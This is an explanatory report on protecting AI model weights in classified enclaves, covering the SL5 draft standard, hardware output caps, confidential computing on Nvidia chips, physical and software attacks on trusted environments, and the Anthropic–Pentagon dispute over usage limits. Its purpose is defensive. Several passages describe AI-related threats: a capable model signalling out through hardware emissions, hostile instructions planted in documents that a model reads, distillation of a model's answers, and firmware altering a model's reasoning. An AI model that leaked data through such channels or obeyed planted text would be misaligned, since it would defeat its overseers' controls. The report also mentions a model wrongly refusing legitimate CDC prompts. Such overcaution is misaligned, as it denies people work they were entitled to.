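The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the top level into a standard that companies can build to. Its contributors include security leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA. The first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge. The attacker can spend years and up to $1 billion on the theft and can use the infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades.

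The draft is mainly for AI companies whose models are close to doing AI research on their own, so parts of it don't suit an agency that only asks a model questions. It focuses on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

The design puts one isolated network inside another. The outer network, which corresponds roughly to a whole classified enclave, can link several sites but has no connection to the outside world. Inside it are "weight enclaves", smaller groups of machines that hold the most valuable weights. Each weight enclave must be in a single building, and no network cable may connect one directly to another.

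An engineer who writes a faster version of the software that runs the model can try it on the outer network with a less valuable model. Before the software can run next to the protected weights, it has to pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature, and the accelerators must run only signed code. The draft also bans interactive coding inside a weight enclave. An intruder who takes over the engineer's computer therefore can't simply write a copying program and run it beside the weights.

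Only staff at the highest of five vetting levels may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Sensitive operations on the weights also need two approvals, which a system can enforce by splitting a cryptographic key between two people so that neither can use it alone.

Traffic between buildings passes through two encryptors in series, made by different companies. The NSA calls this the "Rule of Two". A spy service that has found a flaw in one product must still break the other, unless both makers used the same faulty component. The cables from a weight enclave must also run through hardened, alarmed conduit even when the traffic is encrypted, which is stricter than the usual rules for SCIFs.

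The buildings follow parts of the SCIF standards, including shielding against stray electromagnetic signals. Weight enclaves add shielded racks that weaken such signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. The racks are meant to stop eavesdroppers from picking up the signals and to stop a capable model from sending messages out by varying its hardware's emissions.

Thiergart and colleagues present these requirements as additions to SP 800-53. They intend the complete standard to build on IL6 and will publish a detailed comparison later. A host with IL6 approval should be able to reuse much of its evidence, but it doesn't yet have a full list of what else it would need.

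### A cap on what can leave

The large size of a frontier model makes it harder to steal. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* points out that an answer is usually a few kilobytes, while weights take up hundreds of gigabytes or more. A link can be fast enough to send answers but too slow to steal the weights, so the SL5 draft requires a speed limit on everything that leaves a weight enclave. Hardware must enforce the limit so that an attacker who controls all the software still can't raise it. The serial port on an older computer, for example, has a hardware limit that is typically 115 kilobits per second.

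The draft does not set an exact limit. The table shows the trade-off for a one-terabyte model (eight trillion bits), assuming four bytes of text per token.

| Outbound limit | Time to send the whole model | Text tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 31 million |
| 1 megabit per second | 3 months | 31,000 |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 3,100 |
| 10 kilobits per second | 25 years | 310 |

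At 100 kilobits per second, the cap barely affects ordinary use. The two servers in the earlier estimate had enough memory for about 50 long conversations at once. At 50 tokens a second in each, the model produces 2,500 tokens a second, which fits within the cap. Many models generate long private reasoning before they answer, and the draft suggests removing this text inside the weight enclave to save capacity.

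After 2.5 years a stolen model would be badly out of date. The theft would probably take longer, because real answers use the same link. If they fill four-fifths of it, the thief needs almost 13 years. An administrator may well notice that the link is always full.

A thief could shorten the wait by compressing the weights. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of one byte halves the time to about 15 months, though the copy may work less well. The thief could also send data over several links at once. Ten links at 100 kilobits per second carry as much as one at a megabit per second, so the cap has to apply to the total across all exits.

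Small secrets can get out easily. An adapter (extra weights trained on secret data) could be about one gigabyte and would take 22 hours to send out. If the main model is available elsewhere, the adapter may be the only part worth stealing. A 256-bit encryption key would take less than three milliseconds, and anyone who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only that key to decrypt them.

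The model's answers are also valuable because they can be used to train an imitation. Guo and Tomlinson describe this attack, called distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers to many questions and trains a smaller model to imitate them. At four bytes per token, 100 kilobits per second comes to almost 100 billion tokens a year. That might be enough to help train a useful imitation, although its quality would depend on the questions. This threat matters mainly for models that exist only in enclaves, because a rival can more easily question a public model through ordinary accounts.

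The logs that help administrators detect distillation also contain the questions and answers that an imitator would need to carry it out. A year of answers at the full rate takes up about 400 gigabytes, which fits on one drive. An agency that keeps complete logs for its auditors should guard them as carefully as the weights, both to prevent distillation and to protect the secrets in them.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work. The figures above support the first view for an enclave where people ask questions and read the answers. The second group's objections are stronger for training centers, where other systems may need large amounts of the model's output.

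### Disks, insiders and suppliers

Limiting how much data can leave over the network doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. A fingernail-sized memory card can hold a terabyte, so an administrator who can copy the weights onto one could take them home the same day.

RAND lists several ways a spy service could get an insider, including bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired. Insider risk was one of the few subjects on which its experts broadly agreed, and they considered it serious. RAND also points out that thieves have breached US intelligence agencies, which already vet their staff and isolate their networks.

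In an enclave, analysts work through the gateway, and only a few administrators can reach the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit authorized access to at most a few dozen people, which is much easier for an agency running one finished model than for a company with hundreds of researchers. The two-person rule protects against an administrator who acts alone. It works less well if the same two people are always paired, so NIST's catalog suggests rotating these duties.

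Weights can also leave a building by accident, such as when a technician returns a failed drive to its maker under warranty with readable weights still on it. Encryption helps if the key is stored elsewhere, but destroying the drive is safer and costs little compared with the model.

Suppliers are harder to check. Only a few companies make the main AI chips, so buyers have little power to demand changes. Guo and Tomlinson warn that the rush for AI hardware has also shortened development cycles and left the supply chain concentrated and poorly protected. Software has the same problem. In December 2022, attackers inserted a malicious package called torchtriton into the supply chain of PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit.

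An air gap limits what a corrupted component can steal. Malicious firmware can find the weights but can't send them over the internet, so it needs another way out, such as a technician's laptop or stray radio signals. The same firmware could still sabotage the system without sending anything out, by waiting for a certain date and then shutting the accelerators down or quietly corrupting their answers.

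Thiergart and colleagues ask buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery and to X-ray critical parts. They also want buyers to approach chip makers during the design stage, because most security features can't be added to a finished chip. The tests and X-rays would probably catch counterfeits and crude changes, but they might miss a subtle alteration made inside the factory.

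*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines valuable secrets outside the weights: the techniques and design knowledge that make a model good. A few lines of code or a short conversation can give some of them away. A developer that sends its model to an enclave also has to send software that reveals part of the design, and the host's technicians may need to read that software. A spy could learn a better training method from them without moving a terabyte of data.

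A thief can also steal a copy held outside the enclave. The developer still has the original, and perhaps dozens of copies in commercial data centers. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart mentions that some weights are still on researchers' own laptops, though she expects this to become less common. Improving a Top Secret enclave therefore does little to protect an ordinary commercial model if the developer's offices are easier to break into. The enclave's defenses matter most for a model fine-tuned on secrets, because that model exists only inside classified systems.

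### Is SL5 worth the trouble?

The most obvious objection is the cost. The shielded racks, special construction and staff are all expensive. Keeping two fully vetted staff in the protected rooms around the clock takes 336 working hours a week. At 40 hours each, that requires at least nine people, before allowing for holidays or illness.

The task force argues that waiting would cost more, because companies can't add these buildings and chips at short notice. That is a good reason to start early on the items that take longest, but a weaker reason to pay the full running costs before a model is valuable enough to justify them. The plan to prepare first and switch SL5 on later allows for this. For a small classified enclave, the extra cost should be lower, since the agency already pays for much of the building and staff.

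SL5 would also slow work. Researchers are used to changing code and running it within minutes, and the measures that hurt productivity were among the most controversial with RAND's experts. Thiergart and colleagues reply that researchers can still experiment quickly on the outer network and only need signatures for code that touches the protected weights. They are less confident about training one model across several sites, which they acknowledge could be infeasible because staff might have to carry large updates between buildings on encrypted drives.

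Neither problem is serious for an agency that runs a finished model in one building. Such an agency changes the software only occasionally and already reviews each change. The signing step could still delay an urgent security patch, so the people who approve code need to be on call.

Vetting staff is harder for companies than for government agencies. A private employer can't search intelligence files for a job applicant's foreign contacts, and laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely it can monitor staff. The draft instead relies on long disclosure forms and interviews, and it lets the company's own security chief certify the building. It expresses doubt that either arrangement is good enough and suggests that companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers.

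A classified enclave already has government background investigations for its staff and an outside official to accredit it. Both are advantages, but breaches at intelligence agencies show that they can fail.

Nobody has a good defense against poisoned data. The draft requires staff to hold all incoming data in a separate staging area while automated tools scan it for hidden attacks. People must then review what the tools flag. The draft also says that existing detectors can't reliably stop a sophisticated attacker and that the field needs breakthroughs.

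Intelligence agencies are unusually exposed to this danger because they have to read material written by their enemies and can't turn away suspicious data as easily as a company can. A hostile state could plant hidden instructions in a document it expects the Americans to intercept. Until detection improves, an agency should assume that some hostile text will reach the model, and use the cap and the ban on unsigned code to help limit what the model can do in response.

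### How close is a classified enclave to SL5?

RAND's summary of what SL5 adds lists 17 measures, only one of which is protection equivalent to that for Top Secret and compartmented information. FedRAMP High, the baseline for IL6, appears at SL4. An accredited enclave therefore has some of the measures in the top levels but lacks many others.

| Protection | Accredited classified enclave | What the SL5 draft asks for |
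|---|---|---|
| Network | No internet connection, but sometimes many users | An inner zone for the weights |
| Building | A SCIF for compartmented data; a secure room can be enough for Secret | SCIF-type construction, with shielded racks around the weights |
| Staff | Government clearances | Private vetting, and two people present at all times |
| Software | Scanned and approved | Only signed code next to the weights |
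| Outgoing data | Filters and human review; a speed cap is optional | A hardware cap suited to the model's size |
| Chips | Commercial accelerators | Protections that current chips only partly provide |

A Top Secret enclave in a SCIF, with a small cleared staff, probably meets or exceeds the draft's requirements for the building and for vetting. It can also use NSA-certified encryptors, which meet a higher standard than the commercial ones the draft specifies. It is likely to be weaker in its management controllers, its chips and the large amount of software that runs beside the weights.

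The details of real enclaves are secret, so any rating is a guess. SL4 seems reasonable for the building and staff, and SL3 for the rest. The lower rating matters more because, as RAND warns, strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. A Secret cloud is probably less secure, since it may have no SCIF and its users reach it over a much larger network.

An agency could make some of these improvements without waiting for better chips. It could put a slow link between the weights and everything else, move the management controllers to their own guarded network, and require two people for any operation that can read the weight files. These measures would cause little inconvenience for a finished model that changes only a few times a year.

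## Can the chips protect a model from the people who run the machines?

Two-person rules and limits on outgoing data help protect the weights, but the host enforces them, so the developer has to rely on the host's assurance that its staff comply. The host also has to trust the developer, because it enters secret questions into software that the developer wrote.

An organization that fine-tunes a model on its own data may own the resulting model, as Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* points out. The Navy would be in that position with its mine-warfare model and would want to protect the weights from whoever hosts them.

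Encryption protects stored files, but the machine has to decrypt them in memory to use them. Confidential computing uses hardware to hide data and code from the operator during this stage too.

### From the factory to the first answer

Suppose a developer sends encrypted weights to a contractor's data center that uses Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. The protection starts at the factory, where Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each chip. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the chip never exposes this key to software, firmware or the host. The chip can use the key to sign reports about itself that no other chip should be able to forge.

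*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the accelerator runs only Nvidia-signed firmware at start-up, and that its hardware prevents changes to that firmware until the next reset. The server's main processor creates a confidential virtual machine, an isolated part of the server, and encrypts its memory with keys that the host's operating system never holds. The processor also measures the software loaded there by hashing it.

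The next step is attestation, in which the accelerator and the main processor each produce a signed report of what they are and what they are running. A verifier compares the reports with a list of known good versions. If the firmware is out of date or somebody has altered the software, the check should fail.

Until this point the contractor has held only encrypted files. NVIDIA explains that once the check succeeds, a key broker, a service that holds the decryption key, releases the key into the protected memory. The virtual machine can then decrypt the weights. To reach the accelerator, the weights have to cross ordinary memory that the host can read, so the software encrypts them again before sending them and the accelerator decrypts them on arrival. Each message also carries a tag that reveals tampering, and both ends count messages so they can detect an old one being sent again.

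Questions enter the virtual machine encrypted, and the software inside encrypts the answers before they leave. When the virtual machine shuts down, the system destroys the session keys. The contractor can still switch off the power, but that is a form of denial of service, which Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude from the attacks the design should stop.

### What attestation tells the agency

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is harmless. A developer's program that secretly kept copies of analysts' questions would still pass the check if the verifier's list included that version. The agency therefore has to review the program first and record its hash. Attestation can then confirm that the reviewed version is running.

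The agency can also control what enters and leaves the program. In Nvidia's design for putting closed models on customers' sites, the model provider holds the keys to the weights, and the data owner controls the approved inputs, the outputs and the collection of usage data (NVIDIA). A program that secretly copies a question then has no obvious way to send the copy out.

However, this encryption conflicts with the monitoring that officials expect of a classified system. It stops an administrator from reading the weights, but it also stops the agency's security tools from inspecting the virtual machine. The developer would have to build suitable logs into its own program, and the agency would have to trust them. NVIDIA acknowledges that confidential computing "does not certify a workload by itself", so the official who signs the ATO still has to decide whether relying on the developer's logs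 is acceptable.

### What current chips offer

Nvidia's generations differ a good deal in what they protect.

| System | Main processor | Links between accelerators | Accelerators in one protected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Intel or AMD, with confidential computing | Not encrypted in the eight-chip mode | Up to 8 |
| Blackwell | Intel or AMD, with confidential computing | Encrypted | Up to 8 |
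| Grace Blackwell rack | Nvidia Grace, without confidential computing | Support announced in October 2026; details vary by mode | Not specified |
| Vera Rubin rack | Nvidia Vera, with confidential computing | Protected | 72 |

Eight Blackwell B200 chips have about 1,464 gigabytes of usable memory. The one-terabyte model in the earlier estimate would fit in a single protected group, with room for about 46 long conversations. Eight H100 chips, from the Hopper generation, have 640 gigabytes, so the model wouldn't fit unless the developer compressed it.

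Thiergart and colleagues object in the SL5 draft that memory isolation and code checking on Blackwell depend on the main processor's protected environment. They want the accelerator to enforce both itself, so that an attacker who controls the rest of the server still can't get in. Nvidia's own documents confirm the dependence. Nertney and Mandakolathur require an Intel processor with TDX or an AMD processor with SEV, preferably the stronger SEV-SNP version. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) also describes the GPU's protection as an extension of the processor's.

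Some machines that agencies have or want use the Grace processor, for which NVIDIA lists no confidential computing support. Grace is part of both Venado's Grace Hopper chips and the Grace Blackwell chips that the CIA and NSA lacked. Venado therefore seems unable to run a model in a confidential virtual machine.

On October 21, 2026, Nvidia launched Confidential Bare Metal and extended its confidential computing to Grace Blackwell racks, according to 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report. "Bare metal" means that a customer gets a whole server instead of a virtual machine on a shared one. The customer doesn't have to trust the owner of the building and hardware, but must still trust its own host software and administrators (NVIDIA).

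The new mode suits a developer that wants to run its own servers in someone else's data center. It offers the developer less protection when an agency's staff administer the servers, because those staff would be the trusted administrators. To keep the weights from them, the developer would have to send its own cleared people to run the machines.

Vera Rubin removes the gap left by Grace. Its protected group covers 72 accelerators, 36 Vera processors and the links between them. Los Alamos has ordered Vera Rubin machines, so Mission should be able to use this protection for classified work if the laboratory turns it on. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that are secure on their own, but Vera Rubin doesn't provide this because its protected group includes the Vera processors. A larger group also has more components to check, and an Nvidia talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026)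 called it a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system.

In confidential mode, Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators block the baseboard management controller's routes to users' data and let it read only basic information about the card's health.

Thiergart and colleagues identify another gap, which they call composition attacks. A compromised host might combine several permitted operations so that together they leak data. Checking each operation's signature doesn't catch this, because every signature is valid. Current chips have no mechanism to prevent it.

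### The cost in speed

Asad and Grunseid (2026) report the best public measurements in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran models on the same server with confidential computing on and off, changing nothing else. Confidential computing reduced inference speed by about 1–3% with well-configured software and by as much as 30–40% with standard software. It reduced training speed on eight GPUs by 10–13%.

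The arithmetic hardly slows down. The delay comes mainly from encrypted communication, including every instruction that the processor sends to the accelerator. One instruction took 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. In a simulated step of text generation with about 181 separate instructions, protection made the step take 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded all the instructions once and sent them as a single batch, the slowdown fell to 4%.

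NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance with confidential computing turned on. In its own tests of a 397-billion-parameter model, throughput fell by 1% to 7.5%, or about 4% on average, and only two of the 14 results reached the advertised figure. On the older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that throughput fell by a fairly stable amount, though a larger model reached its limit with fewer simultaneous users.

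For an enclave with 24 accelerators, a 3% loss is less than one accelerator's worth of work, and a 35% loss is more than eight. The difference depends on recent software fixes, which reach an isolated network late, so an enclave that installs patches every quarter could run with the larger loss for months. Confidential mode also disables many of the tools engineers use to find out why a program is slow.

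Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, assumed the chips were secure, so their figures measure the overhead of the protection but not whether it works.

### Attacks on protected environments

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the protected environments of current Intel and AMD server processors. The attacker needs administrator control of the server and enough physical access to attach a device between the processor and its memory. The device cost less than $1,000 to build. The researchers recovered secrets from encrypted memory, including keys that sign Intel's attestation reports. An operator with such keys could make an unprotected machine look protected, and the researchers showed that this could also undermine Nvidia's GPU protection.

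A few weeks earlier, a team that included researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham had published Battering RAM, an attack that used a $50 device on servers with an older type of memory. Intel and AMD responded to these attacks by saying they don't promise that their products will stop this kind of physical tampering. Nvidia said physical controls could reduce the risk.

Some attacks require only software. In January 2026 researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, published StackWarp, an attack that let someone who controlled the host's software interfere with programs inside AMD's protected virtual machines. In tests, the researchers used it to recover a private key and get past a password check. AMD released updates that fix the flaw, which an enclave has to bring in like any other patch. Until it does, its attestation check should reject the old version.

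The SL5 draft's second objection, that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, is too sweeping for Nvidia's. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude only "sophisticated physical attacks" and list basic ones as in scope. One of their stated goals is to ensure that devices inserted on memory connections can't leak data or code. But two months later, TEE.fail used that kind of device, at a price any contractor's employee could afford. A buyer is therefore safer assuming, as the SL5 draft does, that physical attacks aren't covered.

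These results matter more for this use than for most because confidential computing is meant to protect the model from the people who run the machines, and they already have administrator control and physical access. It protects much better against a remote hacker who has taken over the host's software but can't touch the server.

A forged attestation report is also worse than a single leak, because a developer that believes the report will send its decryption key to an unprotected machine. As a precaution, the developer could record the identity of every chip in the approved facility and send keys only to those chips. That would stop an impostor elsewhere, but not a dishonest operator inside the facility.

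### Leaving out the main processor

An accelerator's memory sits in the same package as its computing cores, so it is much harder to tap than memory modules plugged into a circuit board. The recent attacks target the main processor and its memory. A natural response is to design the accelerator so that its security doesn't depend on either.

Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend accelerators, protects a model from the people who run the machines. As Thiergart and colleagues describe it, the accelerator controls which parts of its memory the host can reach, and its firmware checks that operations run in an approved sequence. The host's processor delivers encrypted data that it can't read. The sequence check also addresses composition attacks, in which a host rearranges permitted steps into a harmful order.

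American enclaves are unlikely to buy Huawei chips, but another manufacturer could adopt the approach. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest an alternative that needs no help from chip makers. Developers could fuse many small operations into a few large ones and verify that the large ones don't leak data, alone or in combination. This would be more work for developers, who might have to repeat the verification for each new model. It is probably manageable for an enclave that runs one finished model but difficult for a laboratory that tries new code every day.

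A more ambitious proposal is a dedicated hardware module for weights. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society ranked possible security projects. They placed confidential computing fourth in importance and a "tamper-proof secure weight module" eighth. Neither was among the top six for cost-effectiveness.

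Such a module would do for weights what a hardware security module does for encryption keys, but its size would make it harder to build. A key is a few dozen bytes, and a small chip can do all the work with it. Accelerators have to read a large share of a model's weights for every token it produces, so a module that never releases the weights must contain the accelerators too. At the two kilowatts per accelerator used earlier, a sealed box with eight of them would give off 16 kilowatts of heat. Coolant pipes and power cables would have to pass through the tamper-proof shell, and a technician couldn't open it to replace a failed part without destroying the contents.

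A simpler module could hold only the decryption key and release it to approved accelerators. Ordinary hardware security modules can already do much of this, but they don't protect the weights after decryption.

### Where attestation is worth having

In an air-gapped government facility, attestation is a useful extra layer of protection. The government owns the building, vets the staff and can require two people to be present whenever someone opens a server, which makes an attack like TEE.fail difficult. The developer has already accepted that it must trust the government, as OpenAI did at Los Alamos.

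The main benefit of attestation there is catching altered firmware. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), from the security company Eclypsium, reports a demonstration with Nvidia of how compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it. Eclypsium sells products that look for such compromises, but the threat is plausible, and an air gap doesn't remove firmware that was corrupt on delivery. Attestation would also make it harder for one administrator to copy readable weights, since the files on disk stay encrypted.

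The facility can't contact Nvidia's verification service over the internet, so it needs its own verifier and a new list of approved versions for every firmware update. The decryption key has to be inside the facility as well. Attestation is normally a single check at start-up, so a running model wouldn't stop if the developer became unreachable, but it couldn't restart after a power cut if its key were in California. A sensible compromise is to keep the key inside the enclave in a hardware security module that releases it only to machines that pass the check.

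Attestation does not yet justify running Secret and Top Secret work on the same machine, because StackWarp broke the kind of barrier that would have to separate them.

The case for using the chips' protection is stronger when a commercial contractor runs the machines, because the developer can't vet the contractor's staff as the government can, and the same company may serve many customers. According to NVIDIA, SpaceXAI and Dell already use it commercially to protect model weights on customers' own premises. CoreWeave and Microsoft, which both offer or plan classified services, support it in their clouds, though this doesn't show that they use it for classified work. A contract for a classified system could require this protection, along with locked server cases and government inspectors who look for added hardware.

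The chips protect a model least when a foreign government hosts it, which is also when protection is most needed. An allied government controls the building and could take a server apart at leisure, with far more than $1,000 to spend. The United States therefore shouldn't rely on attestation to send weights to a government it wouldn't otherwise trust with them. For an ally it does trust, attestation can show that the approved software is running and make casual copying by a local contractor much harder. The ally can also use attestation to check that an American vendor hasn't replaced the version its own experts reviewed.

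## Who decides how a model may be used once it is inside?

Attestation can prove that an enclave is running the model version its developer shipped, but not whether an analyst is using it to translate a weather report or to choose targets for an air strike. A developer can investigate suspicious conversations and close the user's account on its own service, but it can do neither when the model runs behind an air gap.

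A US air strike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used his company's tools in the strike, he said he didn't know, according to Biddle.

The most detailed public account of what a developer can see comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), once Anthropic hands its model to the Pentagon or a contractor, the company can't read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The court called the company's military usage policy "a purely contractual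 limit".

### What can enforce a limit

| Means | What it can detect | What it can stop | Main weakness behind an air gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Nothing by themselves | Future models and support, if the developer ends the contract | The developer may never learn of a breach |
| Training the model to refuse | Requests that look forbidden on their face | Single answers | The model can't check who is asking or why |
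| Classifiers | Suspicious questions and answers | Single answers, if the developer sets them to block | Updates arrive late, and only people inside can read the alerts |
| Cleared company staff | What they see in the course of their work | Little directly, though they can object | They can't describe secret work to uncleared managers |
| Government auditors | Anything in the logs | A user's access or a whole system, through the officials in charge | They depend on the government they audit |

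Suppose a contract forbids mass surveillance of Americans. An analyst loads a purchased table of a million phone locations and asks the model which phones visited two addresses on the same day. The table has no column for nationality, and the model has no way to verify whether a court or a lawyer has approved the search. Because the question looks like routine data work, training the model to refuse it would also block a great deal of legitimate analysis, but a model that answers would allow the breach.

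In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which wrongly refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A military headquarters would have less time to wait for a fix, and its staff might not be able to show the developer the refused prompt.

### Two uses Anthropic would not allow

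US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. According to DefenseScoop, Anthropic was the only initial supplier of the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform that also had models in classified work, through a partnership with Palantir. The Pentagon's security agency had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed military customers to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

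In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". On weapons, it argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough, given what a mistake could do. Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, that the proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave".

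Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that every AI contract include "any lawful use" language. The Maryland radio station WFMD reported that a Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". On surveillance, his assurance covered only what the law already forbids, so it did not address Anthropic's worry about surveillance that the law allows.

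Michael also objected to how Anthropic proposed to handle exceptions. By his account, company leaders said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them "in real time to seek authorization". He later described this as a demand for an approval role in operations. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought such a role beyond the usage policy. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

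Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Invoking the Act would imply that Claude was essential to national security, even though the supply chain designation would imply that it was a danger.

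Amodei answered publicly on February 26. He acknowledged that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and accused the company of trying to "STRONG-ARM the Department of War". Hegseth wrote that Anthropic's true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. He barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic and allowed up to six months for the transition.

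The formal designation followed on March 3. It rested on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation and cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two laws, and challenges to one of them go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington.

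In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could reach a deployed model. It argued instead that it couldn't trust the company not to alter a future model secretly before delivery. Fortune (2026) reported that at a July hearing, the government's lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them.

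That worry is technically sound, but it applies to every closed model the Pentagon buys. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon could still choose another vendor. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

The Washington court took the opposite view. In April it refused to suspend the second designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in the supply of AI during a war (MeriTalk). Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government could simply not buy Claude if the model didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On September 25 the judges ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon "had ample support" for seeing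 Claude as a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Differences in the wording of the two laws explain part of the disagreement. The law in the California case concerns what "an adversary" might do to sabotage or subvert a system. The law in the Washington case also covers the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" it. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillful control, which requires no bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who use deception. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling turns a defense against espionage into a way to pressure suppliers.

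Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Unless the court agrees, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the second law.

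### How long it took to replace one model

The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days from early March to remove Anthropic's products, which put the deadline in early September. Vincent reports that on September 10 Michael estimated the removal was about 90% complete, so it was running slightly late. Michael didn't say whether the figure counted systems, users or the amount of work, so the last 10% could be a few small tools or one important system.

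Six months is a long time to depend on a supplier the department has called a threat. The military kept using Claude in the meantime. Biddle cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used it in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", despite Hegseth's ban.

Most of the delay probably came from the work needed to switch models. A replacement needs its own delivery, tests and approvals. Staff then have to rewrite the prompts and software they built for Claude and check that the new model handles the same documents at least as well. Contractors that built Claude into their products had to do the same. Both sides also had reasons to want an orderly change, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help. A supplier that went bankrupt or came under foreign control might not offer that help.

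Isolation gave the Pentagon time to manage the change. The air gap that hid the military's questions from Anthropic also kept the company from accessing Claude, so it could not turn the model off during a war, as Michael had warned in his memo that it might. An agency that rents a model on the developer's own computers lacks this protection, as Anthropic's customers found when they suddenly lost Mythos and Fable in June.

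An agency could make the next changeover faster by moving a small share of each important task to a second model every month and recording what breaks. It should also buy the right to keep running an installed copy for a fixed period after a contract ends, because an air-gapped copy will still work but the agency will need that right to use it legally.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified work on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The first two are essentially the same as Anthropic's red lines.

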